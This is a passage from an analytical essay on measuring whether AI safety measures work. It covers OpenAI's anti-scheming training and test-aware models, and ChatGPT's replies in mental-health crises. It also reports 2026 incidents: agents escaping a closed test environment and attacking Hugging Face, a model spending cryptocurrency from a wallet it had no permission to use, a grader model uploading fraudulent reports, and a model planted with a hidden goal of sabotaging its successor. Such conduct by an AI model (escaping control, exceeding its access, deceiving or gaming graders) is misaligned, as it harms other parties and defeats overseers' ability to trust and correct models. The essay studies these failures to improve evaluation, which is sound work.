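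OpenAI also tested the anti-scheming training on conversations resembling those of real ChatGPT users, in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed code when it hadn't. The training reduced deception there from 31.4% to 14.2%, a fall of 55%, compared with about 97% in the scheming tests. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two differently and doesn't fully understand the gap. One explanation is that the models were less likely to see the ordinary conversations as tests.

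Comparing the model with an untreated copy doesn't solve this problem, because the training can change how the test works as well as how the model behaves. Similarly, the alcohol labels may have changed what women in Detroit admitted. Adding more test questions would only measure behaviour during tests more precisely.

Waiting could make the problem worse. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at improving abilities, the share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. If the coding practice that followed o4-mini's anti-scheming training had a similar effect, the small rise in covert actions to 0.8% may understate how much the safety training had weakened. In July 2026 Apollo Research reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, makes production models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. That finding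 makes it harder to know why visible misbehaviour has been falling in the leading models.

### ChatGPT's replies to people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had made undesired replies 65 to 80% less common in conversations about mental health. OpenAI deployed the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). It published these results on 27 October, so it had at most 24 days of data from real use.

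The announcement combines three kinds of comparison.

| Topic | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Undesired replies in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | From 73% to 8% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | From 23% to 9% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | From 50% to 3% |

In real use, OpenAI compared the update with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August and estimated the rates using its own definitions of a good reply. The automated tests also compared it with an earlier GPT-5, using more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations for each topic. But the clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, so their figures include the effects of every other difference between the two models.

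The clinicians' figures are the smallest, although the clinicians compared the update with the oldest model. Perhaps the August version of GPT-5 handled distress worse than GPT-4o. The clinicians may also have judged harder conversations or applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's automated graders. To show which explanation is right, the same clinicians would have to rate all three models on the same conversations.

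Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies and agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. Their disagreement doesn't undermine the result, because if raters make random mistakes and don't know which model wrote each reply, the mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller.

Besides updating the model, OpenAI had expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. For self-harm, it attributes the 65% fall seen in real use to the improved model together with additional safeguards. That figure is useful for judging the whole service, but it doesn't show what the training achieved.

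These conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages, or 100 per million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1,000 other messages. If the model mishandles 30% of the real emergencies and 1% of the rest, the measured failure rate is 34 out of 1,080, or 3.1%. A better detector that catches the same 80 but wrongly flags only 500 others would give 29 out of 580, or 5%. The measured failure rate would rise by more than half even though the model hadn't changed. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with these because its tools keep evolving.

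In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. It compared replies with and without the summaries, which is a better design than comparing one version with the next. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between the two kinds of reply. That suggests the summaries don't spoil ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show whether the improvement claimed in October lasted.

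The October figures also rely on a surrogate outcome. They measure whether ChatGPT followed OpenAI's guidelines, but OpenAI presumably cares most about what happens to the person. A reply could follow the guidelines perfectly and still fail to get someone to call a doctor.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, models that can take actions such as running programs, left a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California later sued OpenAI. According to the lawsuit, as described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), OpenAI repaired the environment after an outage on 4 July and resumed testing three days later, and by 9 July the agents were back on the internet. No court has tested these allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues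 OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026), and OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

After the attack, OpenAI added monitoring and tightened its research environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

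On 20 September, 23 days later, a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training again and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

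The September incident shows that the safeguards added after July had not closed every route to the internet, but they may still have prevented some escapes. To measure their effect, we would need to know how many agents would have escaped in the same weeks without them, and OpenAI had no comparable training run under the old safeguards.

The September incident, in which one model reached an outside chatbot, did much less damage than the July incident, in which hundreds of agents attacked another company. OpenAI credits an automated monitor with catching the September incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This fits the idea that the new safeguards limit the harm when an agent escapes, but two incidents involving different models and tasks are very weak evidence.

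The 23 days without an escape before September are also weak evidence of success. By the earlier calculation, a gap that long would be surprising only if escapes had been happening more than about once every eight days. That calculation also assumes that as many agents were running as before. A pause reduces the number of agents, so evaluators should count incidents per agent run rather than per week.

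A period that seems quiet may also contain incidents nobody has noticed yet. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, and it had discovered or disclosed most of them only months later. On 26 June, for example, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI found out in September, so an evaluator looking back from mid-July would have missed it. California alleges at least 80 incidents, of which OpenAI had made 27 public.

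OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation, so it will probably record more incidents even if its agents misbehave less. Chicago had the same problem when its police changed how they classified crime. OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity since July. To measure the trend fairly, it would have to apply one detector to the logs from before and after the extension, and count incidents by the date they happened, not the date someone found them.

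Deliberate testing revealed more weaknesses than waiting for failures had. After July, OpenAI reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. Its own agents then searched for weaknesses and found them in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its most capable models without live internet access. The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

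OpenAI predicts that it will have to pause training again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Another pause would be poor evidence that the safeguards had failed, because a developer that detects problems sooner may pause more often.

### Designs that give earlier warning

An evaluator can plant a known fault in a model and see whether the safety training removes it. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, but the researchers probed further and still found cases in which the model pursued it. If they hadn't planted the goal, they couldn't have known whether a clean test meant that the model had no such goal or that the test had missed it. Deeb and Roger planted birthdays in a model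 for a similar purpose when they tested unlearning.

A planted goal may be easier to suppress than one that develops naturally. The researchers also didn't make the model resist the safety training, as a capable scheming model might. So success in removing a planted fault is weaker evidence than failure, which would show that the method can't handle even a fault created for the test.

Held-out tests, which are kept out of training, guard against teaching a model only to pass its tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained their models on a narrow set of situations and tested them on 26 evaluations covering more than 180 environments. According to OpenAI, separate researchers built these with different methods and for different uses. A test is no longer held out once developers adjust training to improve the score on it, so evaluators need to keep some tests back for later versions.

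Developers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages, with a safety review before each: closed research environments, use by the company's employees, and public release. Rare failures can then appear while fewer people are exposed to them. But employees use a model differently from the public, so some failures may still appear only after public release.

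Releasing a new version to randomly chosen users first would also provide the control that OpenAI's October comparison lacked. Suppose the old version mishandles 20% of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania, and the new version 7%, a fall of 65%. A trial would need about 145 such messages in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If these make up 0.01% of all messages, each group would need about 1.4 million messages in total, which a service of ChatGPT's size would collect quickly. Both groups would use the same detector over the same days, so a change in the detector or the users would affect them equally. Some people would get the older replies for slightly longer, but the trial could be short.

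Developers should retest a model after each new round of training and at fixed intervals, because the way people use it changes even when the model doesn't. When they change the test, they should also run the old model's saved checkpoint on the new test. This is like running old and new instruments side by side at a river, except that developers can still do it years later.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to material such as checkpoints and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. With checkpoints from before and after a safety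 step, outside evaluators could run a controlled comparison themselves, using tests the developer has never seen.
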